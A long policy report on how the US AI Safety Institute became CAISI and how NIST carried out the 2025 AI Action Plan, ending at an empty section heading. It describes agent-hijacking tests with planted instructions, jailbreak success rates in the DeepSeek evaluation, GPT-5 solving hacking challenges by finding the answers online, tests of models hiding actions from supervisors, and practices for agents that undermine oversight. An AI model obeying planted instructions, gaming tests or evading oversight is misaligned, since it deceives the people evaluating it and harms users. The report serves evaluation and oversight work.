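The first known American change outside speeches and orders came in March, in the cooperative research and development agreement that members of the AI Safety Institute's consortium signed with NIST. The consortium included companies, universities and other organisations. NIST had sought members through a notice in the Federal Register (2023), partly to meet the requirements of Biden's order, so the agreement was an obvious candidate for the review that Trump had ordered.

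Wired obtained details of a revised NIST agreement, and EMEA Tribune reprinted its report as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST had dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and instead asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It had also removed references to tools for authenticating content, tracking its origin and labelling synthetic material.

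The new wording very likely comes from the January order. "Human flourishing" and "economic competitiveness" are the first two of the order's three purposes, in the same sequence, and the order also contains the phrase "ideological bias". The third purpose, national security, is missing from the quoted phrase. Biometric Update, a trade publication, dated the new agreement to early March and also linked it to the order. It described the change as an instruction to scientists to remove the three terms from their objectives, which goes further than Wired's account of a revised list of skills. A revised list affects whom NIST recruits and what it asks them to contribute, but it does not forbid members to study model safety.

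For standards work, removing content authentication and labelling may have mattered more than removing the word "safety". Both the 2024 standards plan and the institutes' network had made AI-generated content a priority, and it was an established technical subject with its own methods. "AI safety" is a general label, and members could go on testing for biological or cyber risks under another name. Wired did not report the deletion of any reference to such risks.

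NIST later presented its changes as an expansion. It renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and said on its website that much of the earlier work would continue, with more attention to measurement, standards, innovation, investment, security and "economically beneficial adoption". It now welcomed "all interested organizations", whereas in 2023 it had welcomed organisations "interested in AI safety".

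### How critics and the administration read the changes

The administration saw itself as removing politics from AI. Vance said that governments, businesses and non-profit organisations had used the technology to promote unpopular social agendas. On this view, a request to reduce ideological bias would make research more neutral. Many critics thought the request brought politics into a scientific agency. In *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, Whitford (2025) wrote that the directive raised questions about how Republican priorities could shape the way NIST studies and evaluates powerful systems.

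The request adds a legitimate topic to the consortium's work if researchers can measure ideological bias by a method that people of different politics would accept. Otherwise, NIST has to rely on someone's judgement of what counts as neutral, which is the kind of decision Kyle said scientists should not make. Neither Trump's order nor the quoted part of the agreement includes a test for ideological bias.

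Some critics worried more about access and staff than about wording. A former senior Commerce official told Axios (2025) that being "allergic" to the word "safety" might have no short-term effect, but was concerned about the government losing visibility into the most powerful models. At the time, in February, officials were planning cuts at NIST that could have reached the AI Safety Institute. Cuts would also have weakened the American position in standards committees, where NIST's influence depends on its technical staff. Fortune noted that such cuts were hard to reconcile with the views of the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had praised NIST's scientists and their AI work at his confirmation hearing.

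The institute kept its name until June, when Lutnick's department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST changed its standards plan less than the consortium agreement. It reissued the plan almost unchanged in April, so the United States presumably still wanted international standards on the origins of digital content, a topic NIST had reportedly cut from the agreement in March.

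## June 2025: the AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks for the center. It is a press release and has no legal force, but NIST later repeated two of the tasks almost word for word as the center's assignment, so the list is a good guide to the center's purpose in its first months under the new name.

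### What Commerce kept, dropped and added

Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". In his next sentence, he promised that commercial AI would remain secure under the government's national security standards. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece the next day, called this language "somewhat contradictory". It is also unclear which standards had limited anyone, since the institute's misuse guidance and testing agreements were both voluntary.

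In May 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce published a strategic vision for the institute with two core principles, that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. The department wanted societies that uphold "human rights, safety, and trust" to write the rules for AI. That March, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, described its purpose as reducing the risks of models and watermarking content so that people could tell synthetic material from real, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. The table compares that earlier mandate with the June statement.

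| Subject | AI Safety Institute, to January 2025 | Commerce statement, June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with companies | Voluntary, with Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary, with developers and evaluators | Kept |
| Tests for severe misuse | Cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Unclassified tests, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples | Kept, with a shorter list |
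| Work with other agencies | TRAINS taskforce, including defence and energy agencies | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies | Kept |
| Guidance | Draft guidance on misuse of the most capable models | Guidelines on the security of AI systems, and help for industry with voluntary standards | Kept, under the word "security" |
| AI-generated content | A priority for the director and the institutes' network | Not mentioned | Dropped |
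| Safety and human rights as aims | Stated | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Adversaries' AI | Not a published priority | Capabilities, adoption abroad and at home, security flaws, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" | Added |
| Foreign regulation | Not a published priority | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology | Added |
| International standards | Cooperation with allied governments | "U.S. dominance", pursued with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory | Added |

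Bias is missing from the table because the institute had already left it to others in its guidance. Commerce left out AI-generated content, confirming a change NIST had begun in March with the consortium agreement.

Commerce may have dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the list for a practical reason. It asked CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations, and much of what a tester would need to know about nuclear weapons is classified. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, stayed on the list of partners. Commerce also offered its three hazards only as examples, so the omission doesn't rule out work on nuclear or radiological weapons.

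The institute had worked mainly on dangerous capabilities and, to a lesser extent, on protecting models from theft and attack. Commerce kept both areas of work and added adversaries' AI systems, so the center's mandate covered all three senses of AI security. Two of the center's six tasks are mainly about foreign AI. Commerce also named the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, among the offices the center would work with.

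"Dominance" is an odd goal for standards work, because CAISI has no vote in SC 42. It can only supply drafts and technical staff and try to persuade the companies in the advisory group. The 2024 language was also competitive, implying that some societies should not write the rules, but it left room for allies to help write them. Foreign delegates asked to support an American text may find the newer wording less attractive, though this is conjecture because no published ballot would show it.

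The instruction to resist foreign regulation could affect standards more directly. If American experts helped write a detailed standard for testing frontier models before release, an American developer could run one set of tests and show the results in every market, which Commerce would presumably welcome. But a foreign regulator could also make the tests compulsory, and CAISI would then have contributed to the kind of rule it was meant to oppose. Commerce did not say which consideration should take priority. The safest course for an official under this mandate is to promote standards that companies already want, such as those for protecting AI systems from attack, and to be cautious about standards that set conditions for release.

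A week after the announcement, NIST (2025) described the change more modestly in a single slide for its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, an outside advisory body. The slide covered the center's role as industry's main contact in government, its place within NIST and its cooperation with other programmes, but not adversaries' systems, foreign regulation or dominance of standards. One slide has little room for six tasks, so these omissions are only weak evidence that NIST saw the change as mostly administrative. Another slide listed new leaders, including an acting director of NIST and an acting head of its Standards Coordination Office, so the office most concerned with standards had a temporary head when NIST took on the goal of dominating international standards.

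### "Demonstrable risks"

Commerce told CAISI to concentrate its national security testing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", but didn't define "demonstrable". The word could mean that a harm has already happened, or that testers can show that an existing model can cause it.

The second meaning fits the examples better. Nobody can show directly that a model helps people make a biological weapon unless somebody makes one. Evaluators therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as a model's answers to questions about laboratory work, or a comparison of what people achieve with and without its help on a harmless substitute task. The institute had warned that results from simple tests may not hold in realistic conditions. Commerce still counts biosecurity as demonstrable, so the filter must allow indirect evidence.

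Cyber capability is the easiest to demonstrate. A tester can put a model into a simulated computer system, check whether it breaks in, and record each step in a log.

Loss of control should also pass the filter, if CAISI applied it consistently. A tester can give a model a task in a simulated workplace where obeying its supervisor gets in the way of the task, and record whether the model hides what it is doing. The substitute biology tasks that pass the filter are equally open to the objection sceptics would raise here, that the test is contrived and reveals little about ordinary use.

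Other parts of the wording make it harder to fit loss of control into CAISI's mandate. CAISI was to test *capabilities* that may threaten national security, but loss of control also depends on what a system tends to do. Evaluators could still test the component skills, such as working for long periods without supervision or misleading an overseer. Commerce came closest to the subject when it mentioned "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", but it applied that phrase to adversaries' AI. The mandate would clearly cover a Chinese model that concealed its actions from its user, while an American model that did the same would be covered only by the introduction's general reference to threats within systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad".

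The requirement to demonstrate a risk most affects work on dangers from models that do not yet exist. The draft misuse guidance had asked developers to forecast a new model's capabilities before training it. Testers who must demonstrate a risk have to wait until the model exists. Waiting is sensible for an agency with limited staff, but international standards work is slow. If Americans propose a topic only once someone has demonstrated the risk, the finished standard will arrive several generations of models later.

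### A continuation or a narrowing?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy, welcomed the announcement. Its president, Brad Carson, called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carson pointed to the center's work on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation and the risks of both domestic and foreign models, and said that lawmakers now had to give it enough resources and authority. A group that lobbies Congress to fund the center has some reason to stress continuity, but the work listed as kept in the table supports Carson's view. MacKenzie adds that NIST began evaluating frontier AI during the first Trump administration. That description fits NIST's 2019 plan for AI standards better than its testing of frontier models, which the institute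 took up under Biden.

Carvao thought the administration had confirmed its commitment to AI standards while moving the emphasis "from safety to secure innovation". Nextgov also reported a major change and contrasted the new center with Kelly's vision, although it expected testing and guidance to continue. Neither claimed the center would stop testing for severe risks. The case for a real narrowing is based on the text itself, where Commerce dropped AI-generated content, removed safety as an aim, listed fewer weapons and restricted testing to demonstrable risks.

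Tests for cyber and biological misuse cannot show which reading is right, because the center would be expected to run them under either one. Tests of American models for deception or resistance to oversight would be much more informative, because a center with a narrow view of its mandate would have little reason to run them. A finished version of the misuse guidance would also have supported Carson's view, though a staff shortage could explain its absence just as well as a change of purpose. New NIST proposals on frontier risk for international committees would support his view too.

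CAISI's publications are a less reliable guide than they seem to how it divided its work between American and foreign models. CAISI tested American models under agreements with their developers and could keep the results private. It needed no agreement to test a Chinese model that anyone could download, and Lutnick had strong reason to publicise the results. CAISI could therefore have published mostly on Chinese models while doing a good deal of unpublished work on American ones.

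Research on the security of AI agents continued through the change of name. Before June 2025 the institute had studied agent hijacking, which is prompt injection aimed at AI agents. NIST now credits those experiments to CAISI, which concluded that evaluators need to adapt their attacks to each new system and look at results for individual tasks as well as averages. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest the center worked on with the company Gray Swan, in which participants invented new attacks on AI models and defences. The researchers soon used the same methods on Chinese models.

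### The evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention that January. In its July AI Action Plan, the White House had told the center to evaluate the leading Chinese models, and the work also fell under the center's June tasks on adversaries' systems. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic.

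CAISI used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the center ran the models from their weights on its own machines rather than through the developers' online services. That can be true only of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, whose weights are public, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4.

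The main results below come from NIST's summary and two press accounts of the full report, one by Ticong and the other Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

| Measure | DeepSeek | American models | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: solving hacking challenges | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) | Ticong |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real faults in open-source software | 55% | 63–67% | Ticong |
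| Hijacked agent tries to steal two-factor login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% | Ticong |
| Hijacked agent writes phishing emails | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (leading model) | Daily Security Review |
| Answers overtly malicious requests after a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% | NIST |
| Repeats misleading Chinese government narratives, in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% | Ticong |
| The same, in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% | Ticong |

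The American lead was largest in software engineering and hacking. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, much of the lead came from GPT-5 alone. The next-best score was 49.5% in the table CAISI published with its later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model. In separate work on how agents cheat, CAISI also found that on three occasions GPT-5 had solved a Cybench challenge by finding the answer online. Cybench has 40 challenges, so counting three as failures would lower GPT-5's score by 7.5 points and still leave it more than 25 points ahead of DeepSeek.

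How CAISI presented the hacking result matters more for frontier risk than how large the result was. Under the institute's misuse guidance, a high score on hacking tasks is a warning sign, and the developer should consider what safeguards the model needs before release. In September 2025 NIST reported the same kind of score as evidence that American models perform better. A model can be both better and more dangerous, but NIST's summary mentions only the better performance.

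The center also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the model as GPT-5 mini. DeepSeek's list prices were low, but CAISI measured the cost of completing whole tasks, including retries and tool use. The result depends on which two models are compared. CAISI chose a smaller American model to match V3.1's performance and acknowledged the limits of the comparison.

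In a hijacking test, the evaluator gives an agent an ordinary task, plants a hostile instruction in the material it will read, and checks whether the agent carries out that instruction. CAISI ran these tests in a simulated environment. NIST's headline figure is that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. This ratio is sensitive to small changes in the American rate, which was close to zero on some tasks. The rates for particular tasks, such as 37% for the DeepSeek agents and 4% for the American models, give a better idea of the risk to someone using the agent.

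A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. People who hold a model's weights don't need one, because they can retrain the model to remove the refusals. The 94% figure matters more to a company that builds a public product on DeepSeek, because customers could use jailbreaks to get harmful material from the product.

CAISI asked each model 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations and counted the answers that repeated inaccurate or misleading claims of the Chinese Communist Party. NIST reported four times as many from DeepSeek as from the American models. Ticong's figures show that DeepSeek's rate was about double in English and that the gap was much larger in Chinese. Even in Chinese, about seven in eight of DeepSeek V3.1's answers did not repeat such a claim. The Trump administration had asked American researchers to reduce ideological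 bias without saying how to measure it. CAISI's test provided a measure, but it covered only the claims of one foreign government.

The June statement asked for assessments of how widely people use foreign AI, and the center later reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. DeepSeek V3.1 also received 97.5 million queries in four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. That was about a quarter more than an American open-weight model had received in its first month.

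### Objections to the evaluation

*The Demonization of DeepSeek*, by Eric Hartford, a developer who publishes AI models with their refusals removed, was the most detailed attack on the evaluation. Hartford called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". His specific complaints are more useful than that verdict, and some of them are right.

He objected that nobody outside can check the private benchmarks. This is a weakness in a report that a cabinet secretary used to warn people against a competitor's product. The advantage of private tests is that a model cannot have seen the answers in training or look them up online, as GPT-5 did on Cybench. CAISI could have answered much of the objection by letting an independent laboratory rerun the private tests.

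Hartford also complained that the center left out other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, and so could not tell whether the weaknesses came from DeepSeek or from open models in general. He overlooked gpt-oss, an open-weight model that was one of the American models used for comparison, although he mentions elsewhere in the essay how easy it is to jailbreak. Still, one open model is not enough to separate the two explanations. In 2026, CAISI improved on this by comparing GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, with other open-weight models. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably more robust against hijacking, which suggests that the weakness it had found in DeepSeek was not typical of Chinese models.

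He was correct that CAISI did not test American models for American bias. The center put the same 190 questions to every model, so the comparison fairly measures agreement with Beijing, but it can't show which models are politically neutral. The result concerns bias and censorship, and it counts as security only in the sense of guarding against adversaries' systems.

Hartford argued that, on privacy, the report confuses two ways of using DeepSeek. The company's own app sends data to China, whereas a copy of the weights on a private computer sends nothing. The distinction is sound, but the hijacking results still matter for private copies, because an agent running on a private computer reads emails and web pages and can act on a hostile instruction it finds there.

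Hartford also noted that the report has no evidence of backdoors. None of the findings in NIST's summary concerns them, even though Commerce had named backdoors in the June mandate. This absence is little evidence of whether backdoors exist, because ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to contain the trigger that would activate one.

The center's researchers described the findings as preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, Daily Security Review reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was less cautious, saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

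Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that favours a hard line on China, read the same results differently. In *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), he stressed that DeepSeek came close to the American models in science and mathematics and had improved quickly despite export controls on advanced chips. He concluded that the United States should tighten those controls. CAISI's later table supports his point about science, with all seven models scoring between 85% and 91% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge.

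The evaluation's hijacking tests could become an international standard more easily than its measure of Chinese government narratives. The tests work on any developer's model, and any company that deploys agents, whatever its country, has a reason to want them. The narrative measure has no prospect of becoming a standard in SC 42, where China votes.

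## July 2025: what the AI Action Plan told NIST to do, and what was done

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Executive Order 14179 had called for in January. Three presidential advisers, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, signed it. Most of the plan consists of "recommended policy actions" for named agencies. These do not have the force of law, and the ones for NIST have no completion dates. According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), White House officials expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, which would mean by July 2026.

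### Twenty-five instructions

The White House's AI Action Plan names CAISI in 17 actions. One appears twice, word for word, under frontier models and under biosecurity, so the center received 16 separate instructions. Another nine actions name NIST or one of its programmes but not the center. The total is 25, or 26 with the repeat, which fits the "over 25" that NIST (2026) gave its outside advisory committee in progress slides on 27 March 2026.

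| Subject | Instructions that name CAISI | Instructions that name only NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | None | Remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI RMF |
| National security risks of frontier models | Evaluate frontier systems with their developers; build and maintain national security evaluations (repeated under biosecurity); recruit leading researchers | None |
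| Chinese and other foreign AI | Test Chinese models for censorship and party narratives; assess adversaries' systems for weaknesses, backdoors and foreign influence; help gather intelligence on foreign frontier projects | None |
| Evaluation in general | Write guidelines for agencies that run their own evaluations; hold meetings at least twice a year | Develop the science of measuring AI; convene the NIST AI Consortium |
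| Security and incident response | Help developers protect their technology; write standards for high-security data centres; support a centre for sharing threat information; advise on an intelligence-community standard for AI assurance; bring AI into incident response; advise on the government's incident playbooks | Help refine the Defense Department's AI frameworks |
| Interpretability, control and robustness | Join a research programme; help run a hackathon to test AI systems | None |
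| Adoption, science and courts | None | Run standards and productivity projects in particular industries; support test sites for new uses of AI; help develop a market for computing power; invest in automated laboratories; consider a guideline on detecting deepfakes |

CAISI is the sole lead only for the meetings and for three evaluations, which cover frontier models, adversaries' systems and Chinese censorship. In most of the security work, it advises or works alongside much larger departments. The 25 instructions to NIST do not include finishing AI 800-1, the AI Safety Institute's draft guidance on misuse.

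### What CAISI was to test, and what it was to publish

The White House was less restrictive than Commerce, which seven weeks earlier had told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". The AI Action Plan warned that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". The White House wanted the government to understand such risks as they emerge, which allows it to study a hazard before anyone has demonstrated it. The plan's examples were cyberattacks, new security vulnerabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Commerce's June list had left out nuclear and radiological weapons, and neither list includes loss of control.

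The White House also argued for testing American models on the grounds that they are ahead, so their dangers are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. This made domestic testing part of the competition with China and gave CAISI a stronger reason to study American systems than the June statement had. The White House did not extend the argument to loss of control, though it would apply equally well there, because if an American model began to deceive its operators, a Chinese model might do the same a generation later.

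The AI Action Plan mentioned publication only for Chinese models, calling on CAISI to publish evaluations of their censorship "as appropriate". For frontier systems in general, it called for tests in partnership with the developers but did not mention the results. CAISI's work has followed the same pattern. It reported on DeepSeek in September 2025 and, as NIST announced, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Its agreements with American companies allow results to be shared confidentially. According to NIST, they also waive the companies' terms of service so that staff can try to jailbreak the models.

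The March slides list national security tests for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, three of the six kinds of attack or weapon that the White House had named. The work was clearly under way, but outsiders can't judge how good it was. *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a weak source from the news aggregator HeadTopics, describes the center as no longer publishing its assessments in late 2026.

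### China and the international bodies

The passage on standards diplomacy has the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The White House names the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the ITU and ICANN (which coordinates internet domain names) "and others". It does not name ISO or IEC, although the main AI standards committee belongs to them.

The heading describes only part of the complaint. China is not a member of the G7 or the OECD, so its influence can hardly be the main problem there. The White House also objected to "burdensome regulations" and to vague codes of conduct that promote cultural agendas at odds with American values, and these objections apply to allies at least as much as to China. Its only specific charge against Chinese companies was that they tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

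The plan told the State and Commerce Departments to use the US position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to argue for approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The passage mentions no frontier risks. The White House described the kind of governance it wanted but did not specify which subjects it should cover. An American delegate could therefore propose a standard for testing cyber capability if it seemed likely to help innovation, but would have no instruction to do so.

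In the plan's biosecurity section, the White House wrote that it would be essential to work with allies on international adoption of tools for screening people who order synthetic DNA and similar material. This was the closest the plan came to addressing a frontier risk internationally, but the statement did not cover tests of AI models, and none of the section's actions implements it.

The White House may also have cared less about standards committees than about sales. "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards," it wrote in the introduction, and it listed standards among the things to export, alongside chips and models. If enough foreign customers build on American technology, American practice becomes the norm without a committee vote. Some companies had asked for an approach closer to traditional diplomacy. In its advice on the plan, IBM urged the government to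 use the AI RMF to bring allies' policies into line with its own (Schlenoff 2026, *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives*, a slide deck by the head of NIST's AI standards division), but the White House gave the framework no role abroad.

On a March 2026 slide, NIST listed under this instruction its pilot project on "zero drafts", starting texts that it hopes standards bodies will take up. It quoted the instruction only as far as "promote innovation", leaving out American values and authoritarian influence. By then it had released outlines on two subjects, testing AI and documenting datasets and models. The Biden-era standards plan had ranked both subjects as urgent and ready, and neither is specific to frontier models.

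### Control research with a military purpose

In the plan, the White House acknowledged that people understand the inner workings of frontier AI systems poorly and often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. Safety researchers have long argued the same, so this passage is an important counter-example to the expectation that a turn from safety to security would weaken work on loss of control. The White House drew a military conclusion, that such unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and wherever lives are at stake.

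It therefore recommended a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The programme has three subjects:

- interpretability, which means explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings;
- "AI control systems", which the White House did not define;
- adversarial robustness, which means resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail.

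Safety researchers use "AI control" for measures that keep a system from doing harm even if it tries to get around its operators. If the White House meant this, it commissioned research on loss of control without using that phrase. It could also have meant something more ordinary, such as a reliable way for a soldier to override a machine.

Much of the research would serve either purpose. A tool that shows why a model misread a radar image might also show that a model is hiding something from its operators. But a military sponsor might stop sooner, because commanders need systems that behave predictably on missions. Safety researchers also have to consider whether a system behaves predictably in tests because it recognises them as tests, and a programme designed to get AI into service has less reason to fund that work.

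The programme's status in late 2026 is uncertain. In one overview slide, NIST matched its work to ten of the plan's instructions, which did not include the DARPA programme or the related hackathon. That is weak evidence of inaction, since DARPA leads the programme and NIST was reporting mainly on its own projects. Even if the programme succeeded, control research would not reach SC 42 quickly, because NIST had listed interpretability among the topics that needed the most basic research before anyone could write a standard. The White House also asked for "breakthroughs" in this field, not standards.

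### The revision of the AI RMF

The AI RMF is a voluntary guide that helps organisations manage AI risks through four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). Congress had called for it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, so it survived the revocation of Biden's order. The White House told NIST to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from the framework.

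The changes the White House requested do not affect the parts of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) that bear on frontier risk. The framework lists the qualities of a trustworthy system, among them reliability, safety, security, transparency, privacy protection, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. The White House did not ask NIST to remove any of these qualities, but the position of fairness is unclear because an official could treat bias between groups either as part of diversity policy or as a measurable fault in a product.

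The edit may have a drawback for standards work. The framework's executive summary mentions harm to the environment and the planet and says that AI without proper controls can perpetuate inequitable outcomes. The framework takes its definitions of social responsibility and sustainability from ISO and ISO/IEC documents, and NIST promised to keep it aligned with international standards. The more of this language NIST deletes, the further the framework moves from texts that American experts helped to write.

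NIST did not finish the revision within the period in which the White House expected results. In March 2026 it listed a revised framework among its future work. In June its main web page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still described version 1.0 as "being revised". In August its AI resource centre announced, above the unchanged 2023 text, that a revised version was in progress. *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that NIST last edited on 30 September 2026, still listed the framework.

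Removing scattered references should not take a year, so NIST is probably rewriting more than the White House asked. NIST also grouped the new version with products meant to advance the administration's priorities, which suggests a broader rewrite. Meanwhile, NIST has continued to build on the old text, releasing a concept note on 7 April 2026 for a companion guide on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

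### Guidance on evaluation and monitoring

The White House asked NIST and CAISI for guidelines to help federal agencies evaluate AI for their own missions and for compliance with existing law. It also suggested that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. The suggestion is surprising in a plan hostile to regulation, because a test that a regulator relies on can become a requirement in practice.

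By March 2026 the center had three documents to show under this instruction:

- **AI 800-2**, a draft on automated evaluations, gives evaluators methods for making their tests valid, transparent and reproducible. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026, and its slides from that month are the latest evidence of the draft's status.
- **AI 800-3** is a finished paper on statistics. It argues that evaluators should adopt an explicit model for analysing their results. A score on 40 hacking challenges, for example, can describe those 40 challenges or serve as an estimate for hacking tasks in general, and the margin of error is not the same.
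- **AI 800-4**, also finished, deals with monitoring systems after release. It brings together findings from workshops with practitioners and a review of published research, and sets out current practices and difficulties.

In its draft of AI 800-1, the AI Safety Institute named hazards and told developers when to consider delaying a release. AI 800-2 covers how to run a test properly, whatever the test is for. An evaluator could apply it to a model's knowledge of virology or to its handling of customer complaints. Such guidance is easier to bring to an international committee because it contains no recommendation to hold back a product and no sensitive information about weapons, but it also doesn't commit anyone to testing for severe risks.

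The center seems to have had a different audience in mind than the White House did. NIST described the goal of this work as guidelines "for frontier developers", not for federal agencies. Its agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, comes closer to the instruction because it supports evaluating AI when the government buys it.

NIST carried out more of the programme in two later steps. In July 2026 it opened the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models in selected areas on data that others do not have (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). Withholding the data guards against leaked answers, which weakened the public hacking benchmark in the DeepSeek evaluation. On 24 November the renamed center sought comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI"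 stands for super intelligence, by then the administration's official term for AI.

Uplift is how much a model adds to what people can already do, and marginal risk in the draft misuse guidance is based on it. Economists also compare what people can do with and without a model to measure productivity, which the White House had asked NIST to measure too. A sound method for measuring uplift would therefore be useful both to people who promote AI and to people who worry about it, which makes it a good candidate for a standard.

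### The smaller instructions

On several other instructions NIST did something near to what the White House had asked.

| Instruction | Latest published status |
|---|---|
| Standards for high-security data centres | Still planned in March 2026, starting with an industry workshop and a study of gaps in existing standards |
| Meetings on evaluation at least twice a year | NIST counted public webinars by its Information Technology Laboratory, though the White House had put the meetings under CAISI |
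| The NIST AI Consortium | Over 280 members and a wider scope from May 2026, with about 200 new applicants by July |
| Projects in particular industries | Pilots in manufacturing and cybersecurity; roundtables on healthcare, finance and education |
| Guideline on detecting deepfakes | A first kit of tools and test data due in September 2026 |

The White House had suggested healthcare, energy and agriculture for the industry projects. NIST said it had started where it already had contacts. In August 2026, NIST joined the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up AI innovation, through its centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

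Commerce had dropped AI-generated content from CAISI's tasks in June 2025. In July the White House brought part of the subject back with the deepfake item, which treats it as a problem for courts that need to recognise faked evidence. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory had also continued the broader work. Schlenoff lists forthcoming contests on watermarks in AI-generated images and on faked voices, and says one aim is to develop ways to authenticate the source of synthetic content.

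### Incident response and agents that break their limits

The White House told NIST, including CAISI, to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that incident response teams would have standards, practices and tools that cover AI. Its stated aim was to limit damage to critical services and respond quickly if systems fail. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, quoted the passage at the start of a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, which drew more than 400 participants.

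In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of frontier models. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes the target as AI agents that, without instruction, undermine their operators' rules or the safeguards that preserve human oversight. The practices cover preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. A developer would watch for unexpected activity, stop the unwanted behaviour, confirm that it had contained the agents before letting them resume work, and notify the government.

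The October practices are in effect guidance on loss of control, though they do not use the term. They apply even when no malicious person is involved, whereas the AI Safety Institute had assumed one at every step of AI 800-1. NIST presented the practices as progress on the plan's incident-response instruction and drew on SP 800-61, its existing handbook for cybersecurity incidents. Loss of control, which the White House had left off its list of frontier risks, thus entered federal guidance through security procedures, with the National Security Agency as a co-author.

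The practices are voluntary and apply inside companies that build or test frontier models. NIST's longer-term plans could reach more organisations. On 2 November it announced its report on the May workshop, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of SP 800-61 among the main areas for future work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* adds that the agency is considering two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. If NIST writes only Part A, organisations outside the frontier companies will have a federal handbook for attacks on their AI agents but none for harm that an agent causes on its own.

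## December 2025 to February 2026: the institutes' network and the New Delhi summit

In the AI Action Plan, the White House treated international bodies mainly as places to resist regulation and Chinese influence. The center still belonged to one such body, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which its predecessor had helped to launch. By the summer of 2025, two of the network's ten members, the United States and Britain, had dropped "safety" from their institutes' names.

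### How the network dropped "safety"

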